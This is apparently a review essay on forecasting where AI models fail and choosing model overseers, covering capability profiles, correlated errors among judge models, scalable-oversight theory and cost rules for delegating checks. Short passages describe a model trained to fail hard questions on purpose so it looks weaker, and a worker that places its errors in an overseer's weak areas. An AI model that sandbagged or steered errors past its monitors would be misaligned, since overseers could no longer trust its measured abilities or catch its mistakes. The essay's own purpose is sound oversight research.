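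The study has since appeared in *Nature*, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI* (2026). Microsoft, one of the institutions involved, reports in *ADeLe* that the method is about 88% accurate on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. The closest figure in the 2025 preprint is GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88, which is not a percentage of correct predictions and was measured on new questions from familiar benchmarks. Accuracy should also be compared with a baseline, since always predicting success for o1 would have been right 84% of the time. The public collection described in Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0* contains the same 16,108 questions as the preprint.

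Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that public scales could help a dishonest developer. The developer could train a capable model to fail only the more demanding questions, which would make it look like an ordinary weaker model. A person-fit statistic would probably not flag the model's answers as unusual.

### Thirty-five mathematical abilities

*Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong et al., 2026) divides mathematics alone into 35 abilities, including areas of knowledge, such as algebra, and mental processes, such as solving a problem in several steps. A language model marks which abilities each question needs, and experts check a sample of the marks. These marks are only yes or no, whereas ADeLe rates how much of an ability a question needs. The paper then estimates the 35 abilities for each of 41 models, using a form of multidimensional item response theory that replaces the usual formula with a small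 neural network.

Nobody has answered a new question yet, so there is no data to estimate its difficulty from. Zhang and colleagues give every new question the same medium difficulty, so the prediction depends only on which abilities the question needs and how strong the model is in them. The average AUROC was above 0.81 for new questions from the same benchmark and between 0.77 and 0.81 for questions from a different one. In physics, chemistry and computer science, it was between 0.77 and 0.79.

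These figures are close to ADeLe's, but the comparison methods were much weaker. A model's overall accuracy and a one-ability IRT formula both necessarily scored exactly 0.5, because when all new questions are assigned the same difficulty, both methods predict the same chance of success for every question. A one-ability formula with even rough difficulty ratings might have come much closer to these figures.

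A finer profile also needs more data. Only 19 of the 35 abilities had more than ten questions in each of the three mathematics benchmarks. For 14 of those 19, the estimates from different benchmarks agreed at least moderately, with correlations above 0.5. Narrower skills are usually tested by fewer questions, so a rare weakness is likely to be in a skill whose estimates are among the least reliable.

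### How many tasks remain under an error limit?

Pacchiardi and colleagues designed PredictaBoard to measure how much work a company can hand over to a model, which an AUROC does not measure. PredictaBoard scores a model together with a predictor of the model's errors. Scoring only the predictor would reward a model that always fails, because its results are perfectly predictable. The predictor has to judge each task without seeing the model's answer.

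The user first chooses a limit on errors, ε, such as 10%. PredictaBoard accepts every task for which the predicted chance of success is above some threshold. It sets this threshold as low as possible while keeping

wrong answers on accepted tasks / accepted tasks ≤ ε.

The share of all tasks that it accepts is called the predictably valid region.

Suppose a company will use a model only on tasks where its error rate is at most 10%. One model gets 80 of 100 tasks right, but its predictor's forecasts are unrelated to its success. About 20% of the answers will be wrong whichever tasks the predictor accepts, so the company can use the model for almost none of the work. Another model gets only 70 right, but 57 of those are among the 60 tasks that its predictor rates most likely to succeed. The error rate on those 60 tasks is 5%, so the company can use the weaker model for at least 60% of the work.

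Pacchiardi and colleagues tested 41 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, and paired each model with 12 simple predictors that used only the question's text. The best pairs did well with a 20% error limit, but the share of questions on which they could stay within the limit shrank sharply at 10% and was close to zero for limits stricter than 5%. The share was even smaller when the predictors were used on a different benchmark.

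The most accurate of those models was right only 75% of the time, so the exact figures are out of date. On Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra would meet a 5% error limit without a predictor, even if it kept every task. Testing whether a predictor helps a model this accurate would require a much stricter limit, such as 0.1%.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also looked at the five questions that had the highest predicted chances of success (94% to 97%) among those GPT-4o got wrong. All five were short and most looked easy, so the researchers attributed the errors to GPT-4o rather than the predictor. But at least two of the questions seem faulty. One asks for an expression equal to 3 × (4 × 7), and three of its options equal 84. Another asks for the two basic types of cell and lists the right answer twice with different spellings. On these, GPT-4o may have chosen a correct option that wasn't the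 one in the answer key.

### Does a model know its own weak points?

If models could tell which tasks they would fail, an overseer could pass those tasks to someone else. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, tested whether they can, using 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems and 38 models. Each problem had two versions, one with a passage that looked relevant but did not affect the answer. In separate conversations, the models rated each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it.

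The table groups the results by each model's rating of the original problem. The last column shows how often a model failed all ten attempts at the original.

| Model's difficulty rating | Right, original version | Right, with misleading passage | Drop in points | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 | 66.6% | 49.0% | 17.6 | 14.2% |
| 4.2–6.5 | 67.7% | 53.4% | 14.3 | 12.8% |
| 6.6–7.5 | 59.4% | 49.1% | 10.2 | 20.4% |
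| 7.6–9.5 | 38.1% | 32.0% | 6.1 | 42.3% |

The models did much worse on the problems they rated hardest, so their ratings had some predictive value. But they did no better on the problems they rated easiest than on the next-easiest group, and the overall correlation between rating and accuracy was weak (−0.185).

The misleading passage lowered accuracy most on problems that the models rated as easy, but part of this pattern arises because a model that never solves a problem can't do any worse when a distraction is added. Such cases were three times as common in the hardest group as in the easiest. When Akimitsu left out the problems that a model solved less than 20% of the time, the pattern weakened and was no longer statistically significant. The models lost 26% of their right answers in the easiest group and 16% in the hardest. The safer conclusion is that a low difficulty rating gave no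 protection against being misled.

The mistakes were also hard to see. When Akimitsu asked for an explanation, the final answer followed from the stated reasoning about 86% of the time on the original problems and 85% of the time with the misleading passage. An overseer that checked only for this consistency would have missed most of the errors the passage caused. Models that reason by default were more accurate overall, but the passage lowered their accuracy by about as much as other models'.

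Asking a model to rate its own skill at a whole type of task, based on a description, is also comparatively unreliable, according to *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025). In that study, success on one task was a poor guide to success on another that used the same dataset. However, models tended to be more accurate on the individual cases where they gave more extreme probabilities, even though those probabilities were poorly calibrated.

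A model's confidence in a particular answer may therefore be a better warning of failure than a forecast it makes before starting the task. This won't be true of every model, since Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly ever withdrew a wrong answer in Cacioli's test.

### Rare failures on easy tasks

A predictor can score well on all the usual measures and still miss every elementary failure. Suppose a model attempts 900 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, and fails nine of the easy tasks and 50 of the hard ones. A predictor based only on whether a task is easy or hard gives each easy task a 99% chance of success and each hard task a 50% chance. These probabilities match the actual success rates exactly. The predictor's AUROC is 0.90, higher than ADeLe achieved for any of its 15 models, but it cannot identify which nine of the easy tasks the model will fail.

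If a company then gives the model only the easy tasks, the predictor becomes useless, because it makes the same forecast for all of them. PredictaBoard's measure shows this only when the error limit is strict. With a 5% limit, 90% of the tasks remain, but with a 0.5% limit none do, because the model fails 1% of the easy tasks and the predictor doesn't distinguish those from the rest.

More detailed ratings would help only if they captured what sets those nine tasks apart. ADeLe's scales measure what makes a task demanding, and these tasks are easy. A narrower scale, such as one for counting, might find a few of them, but failing one prompt is only weak evidence that a model will fail a similar one. Predictors could also use the model's internal activity as it reads the task. PredictaBoard allows this, but its first predictors did not do it. Such a predictor would still need examples of failure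 to learn from, and the 900 easy tasks provide only nine.

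## What must a model be good at to oversee another model?

An overseer must catch errors on the tasks where the worker makes them. Two overseers with the same average accuracy can differ tenfold in how many errors they miss, depending on whether their weaknesses overlap with the worker's. Current models' errors overlap considerably, even when the models come from different companies. Being able to solve a task helps a model judge other models' answers to it, but less than one might expect.

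### The missed-error rate

Suppose the worker gets task i wrong with probability eᵢ, and the overseer accepts the wrong output with probability mᵢ. The chance of a missed error on that task is eᵢ × mᵢ. The average over all tasks has two parts:

mean(e × m) = mean(e) × mean(m) + cov(e, m).

The covariance, cov(e, m), is the average of (eᵢ − mean(e)) × (mᵢ − mean(m)). It is positive when the overseer tends to miss errors on the tasks the worker gets wrong most often, and negative when the overseer tends to miss them on tasks the worker usually gets right.

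The table shows three cases in which e and m both average 10%. In the first, both rates are 10% on every task. In the other two, each rate is 42% on one fifth of the tasks and 2% on the rest.

| Weak areas | Outputs that are missed errors | Share of the worker's errors that the overseer misses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 10% |
| The same fifth for both | 3.56% | 35.6% |
| A different fifth for each | 0.36% | 3.6% |

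The second figure is 0.2 × 0.42² + 0.8 × 0.02², and the third is 0.4 × 0.42 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.02².

An overseer that shares the worker's weaknesses can miss more of the worker's errors than one that is much worse on average. If we halve all the miss rates of the overseer that shares the worker's weak fifth, its average miss rate is 5% and its missed-error rate falls to 1.78%. If we double all the miss rates of the overseer with a different weak fifth, its average miss rate is 20%, but its missed-error rate is only 0.72%.

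A tester who plants errors evenly across the tasks would measure a 10% miss rate in all three cases in the table. Only a test on this worker's own errors would produce the figures in the last column.

### What a single ability score leaves out

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, predict the success of oversight from a gap in general ability. They model oversight as a contest between an overseer and a usually stronger system that tries to get past it. Each side has an Elo rating, as in chess, and the overseer wins with probability

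1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)),

where E_G is the overseer's rating and E_H is its opponent's. Equal ratings give the overseer a 50% chance, and a deficit of 400 points gives it about 9%.

Engels and colleagues relate these ratings, which measure skill at one kind of oversight, to general ability, g, through a curve with two plateaus. Below some level g₁, a model is too weak to do the job, so small gains in g make no difference. Between g₁ and a higher level g₂, skill rises linearly with g. Above g₂, the model does the job as well as it can be done, so further gains in g don't improve its skill. Their examples of the two plateaus are a toddler playing chess and a superintelligence playing noughts and crosses.

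Engels and colleagues measure a model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They call this measure imperfect, partly because it may reflect what people like as well as how capable a model is.

The theory allows for differences between kinds of oversight, because each has its own curve. For a gap of 400 points, the estimated chance of success ranged from 9.4% to 51.7% across four kinds, even with the best chain of intermediate overseers, each checking a slightly stronger model. But within one kind, the theory predicts the same result for two overseers with the same general rating, whatever their weak areas are, so it would not distinguish between the three cases in the table above.

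General ability matters most when the gap is very large. If an overseer can't follow the worker's output at all, m is close to 1 on every task, so the covariance is close to zero and the missed-error rate is about equal to the worker's error rate. Overlap becomes important once the overseer can catch most errors, and a company would only consider relying on an overseer that can.

Engels and colleagues also study opponents that are trying to win. A worker like that could choose where to make its errors. In the example, if it put them all in the overseer's weak fifth, the overseer would accept 42% of them. An average over tasks is a poor measure of protection against such a worker, since it can look for the overseer's worst skill.

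Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, likewise give each model a single capability number in their theory. They have two AI advisers work through a disagreement together before a weaker judge decides, and report that the judge was right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after an ordinary debate. One way this can fail is that both advisers settle on the same wrong answer, which the paper calls the "agreement trap". The analysis starts from cases where the advisers disagree and one of them is right, so it leaves out errors that both make from the start, which no disagreement would reveal.

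### How much do models' errors overlap?

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a version of the missed-error formula for two models that judge the same false claims. If the models accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance that both accept it is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)],

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With error rates of 10% and 5%, both models would be wrong on 0.5% of claims if their errors were independent, and on as many as 5% if the better model's errors were all shared.

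In the earlier example with the same weak fifth, ρ is 0.28, which is a realistic value. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on five datasets and found an average correlation of 0.25 between the models' stated verdicts. The average was 0.28 when they used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity to predict whether a claim is true.

Correlation between the two models' errors matters more as the models improve. If both models have error rate p and their errors have correlation ρ, they both err with probability p² + ρp(1 − p), where the first term comes from chance and the second from correlation. With ρ at 0.3 and error rates of 20%, the terms are 4% and 4.8%, so chance and correlation contribute about equally. With error rates of 1%, they are 0.01% and 0.3%, so nearly all the shared errors come from correlation.

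The best current models also seem to have the most correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better response in 400 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark where the preferred response is known. The three were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

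Hossain and colleagues convert such correlations into an effective number of judges,

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the actual number and ρ is the average correlation. By this measure, the three leading models are worth 1.4 independent judges, and ten open-weight judges with a correlation of 0.21 are worth 3.5. A company that adds a second and third leading model to its checks gets much less extra protection than the number of models suggests.

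Wrong labels could explain some of the correlation, because good judges will all be marked wrong when the reference answer is wrong. If 3% of labels are wrong and two judges otherwise make independent errors on 5% of pairs, their measured correlation would be about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of labels barely changed the correlation between the open-weight judges, but those judges were wrong on more than a third of pairs, so a few bad labels would affect their correlation less. Label errors alone may not account for the 0.56 correlation, but the true correlation for leading models could be well below that.

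Difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain the overlap. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard the weaker, open-weight judges had found each pair, the average correlation between leading judges stayed at about 0.47.

### Does a different kind of model help?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy. This correction is necessary because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of items. A simple measure subtracts that chance agreement:

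k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two models were both right or both wrong on 91% of items, k would be 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version, CAPA, also uses the probability each model gives to every option and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

In one experiment, nine models judged the answers of 39 others to 8,707 questions, without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, but 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on a multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

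After Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy of the model under review, its similarity to the judge still correlated with the score the judge gave it, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 depending on the judge. At a given accuracy, a higher score means the judge accepted more wrong answers or rejected fewer right ones. Excluding a model from judging its own work does not remove this bias, because the judge also favors other models that are similar to it.

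They also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern, and also found that models made more similar errors when they shared a developer or architecture. The overlap may extend beyond language models. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, a different type of judge called a decision model.

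The benefit of choosing an overseer from another model family may be small. With one kind of probe, Gorbett and colleagues found that the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another kind of probe, those shares were 8.4% and 8.9%.

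Two of the five families contained only one model each, and those two models were less accurate than average. Because they appeared only in cross-family pairs, they made such pairs look worse. Without them, the benefit of using models from different families was still at most about one percentage point. Individual pairs varied much more, from 0.5% to 29%. A company would learn more by measuring the pair it plans to use than by checking that the two models come from different families.

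Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different providers were about as correlated with one another (0.42) as three Gemini models were (0.40). The correlation between leading models and small open-weight ones was 0.07, but the small models were right on only 66% of pairs.

A company can use the formula to work out what it would gain and lose by using the small model as a checker. Suppose the worker is wrong 8% of the time and a person reviews every case where the two models disagree.

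| Checker | Checker's error rate | Correlation with the worker | Both wrong | Cases sent for review | Reviewed cases where the worker is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading model | 8% | 0.56 | 4.8% | 6.5% | 1 in 2 |
| Small model | 34% | 0.07 | 3.6% | 34.8% | 1 in 8 |

The much weaker model misses fewer errors, but it sends more than five times as many cases for review. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much work a review takes and how much harm a missed error does. The figures also depend on the assumption that a worker's errors overlap with its checker's as much as the errors of two judges of the same fixed responses do. Gorbett and colleagues, who also studied fixed items, suggest that errors could be more correlated when one model checks text that another wrote.

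A company can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of statements of which exactly one was true, such as that 61 is below 72 and that it is above 72. If two models both accept both statements, they must share an error. The test misses a shared error when both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because their answers are then consistent. Once corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the test found between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted on three of the datasets. It gives a minimum for the overlap in the models' errors, so a low result doesn't mean that the true overlap is low.

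### When can a peer replace a stronger checker?

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested whether a checker has to be more capable than the model it checks. Their method doesn't ask the checker for a verdict. It measures how improbable the checker finds the other model's answer, word piece by word piece:

exp(−(1/T) Σ ln pₜ).

Here T is the number of word pieces in the answer, and pₜ is the probability the checker gave to piece t. If the checker gave every piece a 50% chance, the result is 2. If it gave every piece a 1% chance, the result is 100, which suggests that the answer may be wrong.

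On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, this measure separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. The answering model's own uncertainty scored about 0.59. The size of the checker's advantage in accuracy made no clear difference to the AUROC (a correlation of 0.12). Some of the best results came from pairs of models of similar size but different families. With Qwen-7B as the checker, the AUROC was 0.90 for answers by OLMo-7B and 0.84 for answers by Qwen-0.5B, although the accuracy gap was twice as large with Qwen-0.5B.

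On TriviaQA, where models must produce facts without a list of options, a stronger checker did help. The accuracy gap and the AUROC had a correlation of 0.63, and the AUROC averaged 0.78 for pairs with large gaps, compared with 0.59 for pairs with small ones. When Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B, which was almost equally accurate, the AUROC was 0.42, which is worse than guessing. Gorbett and Jana suggest that models of similar size may lack the same facts, so the checker doesn't assign a low probability to a wrong answer. In the missed-error formula, this would mean that e and m are high on the same questions.

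This is some evidence that a peer can check some tasks well enough, but no model had more than 8 billion parameters, and no checker was less accurate than the model it checked. "Peer" here means a model of similar size, and peers could still differ in accuracy. Qwen-7B, for example, was 15 points more accurate than OLMo-7B on MMLU. There were also so few pairs that a moderate benefit from a stronger checker on MMLU could have gone undetected.

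Gorbett and Jana also tried two more familiar ways of checking. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, having the checker solve each problem itself and comparing the two answers gave an AUROC of 0.90, while asking the checker whether the other model's answer was correct gave only 0.60. The checkers evidently had more information about the problems than their verdicts reflected.

### Does solving a task mean being able to judge it?

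If a model that can solve a problem can also judge other answers to it, a company could learn most of what it needs to know about an overseer from an ordinary exam. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the two abilities go together in 11 models. Each model answered questions from 21 tasks and separately judged whether three smaller models' answers to the same questions were right.

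At first sight, a model's ability to judge answers to a question seems very strongly linked to its ability to answer the question itself. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score of 89% as a judge on questions it had answered correctly and 33% on the rest. F1 combines the share of the judge's approvals that were right with the share of right answers that it approved. All 11 models showed a similar gap.

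Most of the gap instead comes from the judges' tendency to approve answers. On average, each judge called between 11 and 22 percentage points more answers correct than really were. This tendency helps a judge score well on the questions it can solve, because the smaller models tend to solve those too, so most of the answers to them are right.

To remove this effect, Lin and colleagues calculated a partial correlation. Let G record whether the judge solved the question, J whether its verdict was right, and A whether the answer under review was right. Then

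r(G, J | A) = [r(G, J) − r(G, A) × r(J, A)] / √[(1 − r(G, A)²)(1 − r(J, A)²)].

On the three datasets reported in detail, the correlation between solving a question and correctly judging an answer to it was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 cases and never reached 0.5. Correlations between yes-or-no results often can't get close to 1, so the link may be somewhat stronger than it appears. But judges clearly made mistakes on questions they could solve. On MMLU-Pro questions they had answered correctly, even Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 were only about 60% accurate at judging wrong answers.

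*S2J* (2025) measures the solve-to-judge gap as the probability that a model misjudges an answer to a problem it can solve. It also finds evidence that solving ability limits judging ability. Models that were better at solving problems were better judges, but all the models judged about equally well when given the correct answers.

Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026), in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, report a much stronger link between solving a problem and assessing a solution to it for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The models had to name the first wrong step in a written solution, or say there was none. They were right 34 to 46 percentage points more often on problems they had solved themselves than on problems they had not.

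This result deserves less weight than Lin and colleagues'. The two models were right on 73% to 97% of the solutions without errors but only 5% to 10% of those with an error, so the comparison again depends heavily on the share of solutions that were correct in each group, which Zhang and colleagues didn't control for.

The scoring also seems to have been too strict. In one case, GPT-4 correctly spotted that a solution had confused the signs of sine and cosine, but it labeled the error as step 3 when the answer key had step 2. The key counts steps from zero, so the model may have counted from one. GPT-5's score of 30.5% on the MATH problems is implausibly low for its generation, which suggests that the scoring rejected some correct answers there too.

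Lin and colleagues strengthened the link by showing the judge its own earlier answer as a reference. The partial correlation rose by about 0.35 on average and passed 0.5 in 22 of 33 cases. On MMLU-Pro, the reference improved judging by models that answered more than half of the questions correctly. Weaker models did worse because a wrong reference led them to reject right answers.

An overseer that compares the worker's answer with its own will miss an error mostly when it has made the same mistake. A company choosing an overseer could therefore estimate how often a candidate would miss errors by giving it and the worker the same exam and counting the questions on which they give the same wrong answer. This works only when a task has a definite answer. A research report or a large change to a program usually doesn't have one, so the company would have to test the overseer's verdicts on such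 work directly.

### Does training on easy items carry over to hard ones?

People can reliably check answers to easy tasks but often can't check answers to the hardest ones. If training a model on easy tasks also improved it on hard ones, developers could train an overseer on work people can check and then use it on work they can't.

Kordi and colleagues recount promising early results from Hase and colleagues (2024), who found that models trained on easy data often did about as well on hard problems in the same field as models trained on hard data. But some researchers found that hard examples were the best training even for easy problems, and others found that training worked best when its difficulty matched the test's.

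Kordi and colleagues used a finer scale, sorting the questions in six benchmarks into ten equal groups by their estimated difficulty for models. They then trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine.

Training on one group of questions helped most with groups of similar difficulty. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and with a large enough gap the trained model sometimes did worse than before training. This happened whether the training questions were easier or harder than the test questions. On BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks, models trained on the hardest questions got worse at the easy ones.

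The two studies are less contradictory than they look. Hase and colleagues sorted questions mainly by human measures of difficulty, which hardly correlate with difficulty for models. Their "easy" training data therefore probably included many questions that are hard for models. They also used only two or three difficulty levels, so their easy and hard questions were closer in difficulty than questions at opposite ends of a ten-step scale.

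The studies also made different comparisons. Hase and colleagues compared easy training with hard training, while Kordi and colleagues compared each trained model with the same model before training. If neither kind of training helps much, the two will look about equally good in the first comparison and show little or no benefit in the second. On ARC, a set of school science questions, Kordi and colleagues found almost no benefit at any distance.

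Their own experiment may understate how well training can carry over. In four of the six benchmarks, each group had fewer than 150 questions, which is very little training data. They also trained the model only to imitate correct answers, whereas some of the studies that found better transfer used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts.

The larger gap for oversight is that Kordi and colleagues trained models to answer questions rather than to judge answers. They mention one study that looked at both, in which Sun and colleagues (2024) found that training on easy data did not necessarily make models better at solving hard problems. However, reward models, which score other models' answers, could apply what they had learned from easy data to hard problems. If that holds for current models, an overseer trained on easy work might be useful on harder work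 even when a worker trained the same way is not.

Goel and colleagues studied a related case in which a weak model labels the training data for a stronger one. Across 12 pairs of small models and 15 tasks, the stronger model's accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5% on average, above the weak model's 79.2%. The stronger model gained more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes before training. Overlap in mistakes therefore matters in training as well as in checking, because a supervisor can't correct a mistake it also makes.

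Kordi and colleagues conclude that good results on hard benchmarks don't justify assuming good results on easy ones. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because it measured the effect of a small amount of extra training, whereas a finished model has learned from data of every difficulty. But testing an overseer at every level of difficulty is still sound advice, especially if its developers trained it mainly on very hard problems.

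## How should a profile decide what to delegate and what to check?

A company should decide this separately for each class of work. It can let a model approve work in a class when the errors the model might miss would cost less, on average, than the best alternative check. It should calculate that average using the highest miss rate that is plausible given its test results. An overseer with a weakness can then be safer than an evenly good one if the weakness is known, but much more dangerous if nobody knows about it.

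### The decision rule

As before, let e be the worker's error rate in a class and m the overseer's miss rate, and suppose that each missed error costs C. Delegating the class then costs e × m × C per case on average. The alternative is usually a person, who costs r per case and misses a share h of the errors. The company should delegate when

e × m⁺ × C < r + e × h × C,

where m⁺ is an upper bound on the overseer's miss rate. The right-hand side is the full cost of the alternative check, including the errors it misses.

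Suppose two overseers, X and Y, each miss 10% of errors overall. X misses 10% on every kind of case, while Y misses 2% on four fifths of the cases and 42% on the rest. A miss costs 1 in the larger group and 10 in the smaller. A person would miss 5% of errors and cost 0.5 per case. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume every case contains an error, so e is 1.

| Overseer | Expected loss if it checks everything | Expected loss if a person checks the second class |
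|---|---|---|
| X | 0.8 × 0.10 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.10 × 10 = 0.28 | 0.08 + 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.05 × 10) = 0.28 |
| Y | 0.8 × 0.02 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.42 × 10 = 0.856 | 0.016 + 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.05 × 10) = 0.216 |

A company that knew only the 10% average would expect a loss of 0.28 from Y and get three times that. If it knew Y's profile, it would do better with Y than with X. It wouldn't need the person, because X's loss in the second class is the same as the person's, so using Y for the first class and X for the second also gives a loss of 0.216.

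The decision depends on how often the worker is wrong, because the company pays a reviewer for every case but loses money only on errors that are missed. If one output in ten were wrong, having Y check the second class would cost 0.42 per case and having the person check it would cost 0.55, so delegating to Y would be cheaper despite its 42% miss rate. If a miss cost 100 instead of 10, Y would cost 4.2 per case and the person 1.0, so the person should do the checking.

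The formula leaves out false alarms. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) include them in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, where OpenAI's automatic code reviewer should report a possible fault only if the expected saving exceeds the time a person needs to verify the report plus the expected harm of a false alarm. They accepted a somewhat lower catch rate because engineers bypass a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. This makes sense for an assistant whose user still reads the code. When the overseer's approval is final, a missed error usually does more harm than a false alarm, so the overseer should flag more.

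### How good is the alternative check?

A person who misses only 5% of errors may be hard to find. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers of the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one routine permission request. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands overall, but their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which a model does the checking, blocked 89%.

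By these figures, the model would be the better check even if the people worked for free. Using both would raise the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because people stopped just six commands that auto mode allowed. But the testers had nothing of their own at risk, and Anthropic sells the product that did well. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. People may therefore check more carefully when they are asked less often and about something that matters.

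*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates a reviewer who tires as a guard model sends the reviewer more cases. Fatigue can undo the benefit of routing work to people. If the workload raised the person's miss rate in the second class from 5% to 20%, Y's expected loss would rise from 0.216 to 0.516, nearly twice X's.

More time doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told people that a model was usually but not always right, then measured how well they judged its answers. In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could question the model, whose initial answers were right on three of the four. Participants scored 71%, but would have scored 75% by accepting the model's initial answers.

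In the second study, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. The research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. They scored 74%, or 73% if they also had the model's suggestions on what to look up. Ten other people who never saw the model's answers also averaged 73%, but two of them beat all 106 freelancers.

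The models in these studies are old, the questions had only two options, and ten people are too few for a firm comparison. In the first study, showing people arguments for both answers had some promise. Those who read them did better when the model was wrong, although their overall accuracy was not significantly higher. A sensible precaution is to have reviewers record a verdict before they see the overseer's, and to measure their miss rate under the conditions they will work in.

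Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model did better than either the model or people did alone. Those working with the model had probably answered the questions they knew and accepted its answers to the rest. If so, human review adds most in classes where the reviewer knows something the model doesn't.

Sometimes it is too expensive for people to do the whole check. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how the nonprofit evaluator METR investigated a hack by a swarm of AI agents. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. METR spent roughly $400,000 having AI read them, and still wasn't sure it could trust the results. In such cases the company has to delegate the reading and can only choose how much to spot-check.

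### The cost of knowing a miss rate

If an overseer catches all of n known errors drawn at random from a class, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is

m⁺ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

or roughly 3/n. An overseer with a higher miss rate would have less than a 5% chance of such a clean result. With 300 errors, the bound is about 1%.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) uses a model grader to find answers that inappropriately agree with the user. The grader found all 131 such answers that a majority of human annotators had identified, though its true miss rate could still be as high as 2.3%. It also flagged 24 of the 168 answers that the majority considered acceptable.

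The number of errors needed in the test depends on the stakes. In the second class of the example, delegating is worthwhile if the overseer misses less than 10% of errors, so catching 29 out of 29 is enough. In the first class, it is worthwhile at any miss rate below 55%, so catching four out of four is enough. But a good overseer can fail the 29-error test by bad luck. One that misses 2% of errors has only a 56% chance of catching all 29. A test with 46 errors and one miss allowed gives the same assurance, and this overseer would pass it 77% of the time.

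If a worker is wrong 2% of the time, people have to check about 15,000 outputs to collect 300 known errors. Checking a random sample of the outputs that the overseer has approved takes less work. If a sample of 300 contains no errors, at most about 1% of approved outputs are wrong, and e × m is no higher than that.

This assumes that people can recognise an error. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, an OpenAI researcher said that even very experienced engineers found it hard to judge a review comment on code they did not maintain.

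Dividing the work into more classes multiplies the number of test cases needed. With twenty classes and a separate 95% bound on each miss rate, at least one bound could easily be too low. To be 95% confident that all twenty miss rates are below 1%, the company needs about 600 cases without a miss in each class, or 12,000 in all.

It can save effort by not sampling every class equally. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes having a model rate every case and people rate a subsample, with more human ratings where the model's ratings are less predictable. A standard formula from survey sampling also takes account of costs. To estimate the total loss as precisely as possible, the sample from each class should be proportional to

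share of the work × C × √(m(1 − m)).

For Y, this puts about 90% of the sample in the second class, which has only a fifth of the cases.

Cases still need checking when the overseer seems certain. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a model judged five times whether each response showed that an attack had got past a chatbot's safeguards. A person then checked all 341 responses with split verdicts and 80 with unanimous ones. The person agreed with the model on 56% of the split cases and 79% of the unanimous ones. With only one checker, some of the disagreement may be that person's error, but checking only the split cases would have missed the disagreements on about one in five unanimous verdicts.

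### How laboratories test model overseers

Laboratories already delegate roughly by class. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sorting the agent's actions into three tiers. Reading files needs no approval. Editing files inside the project doesn't either, because people can review those changes later. Everything else, such as running commands, goes to a model that approves or blocks it.

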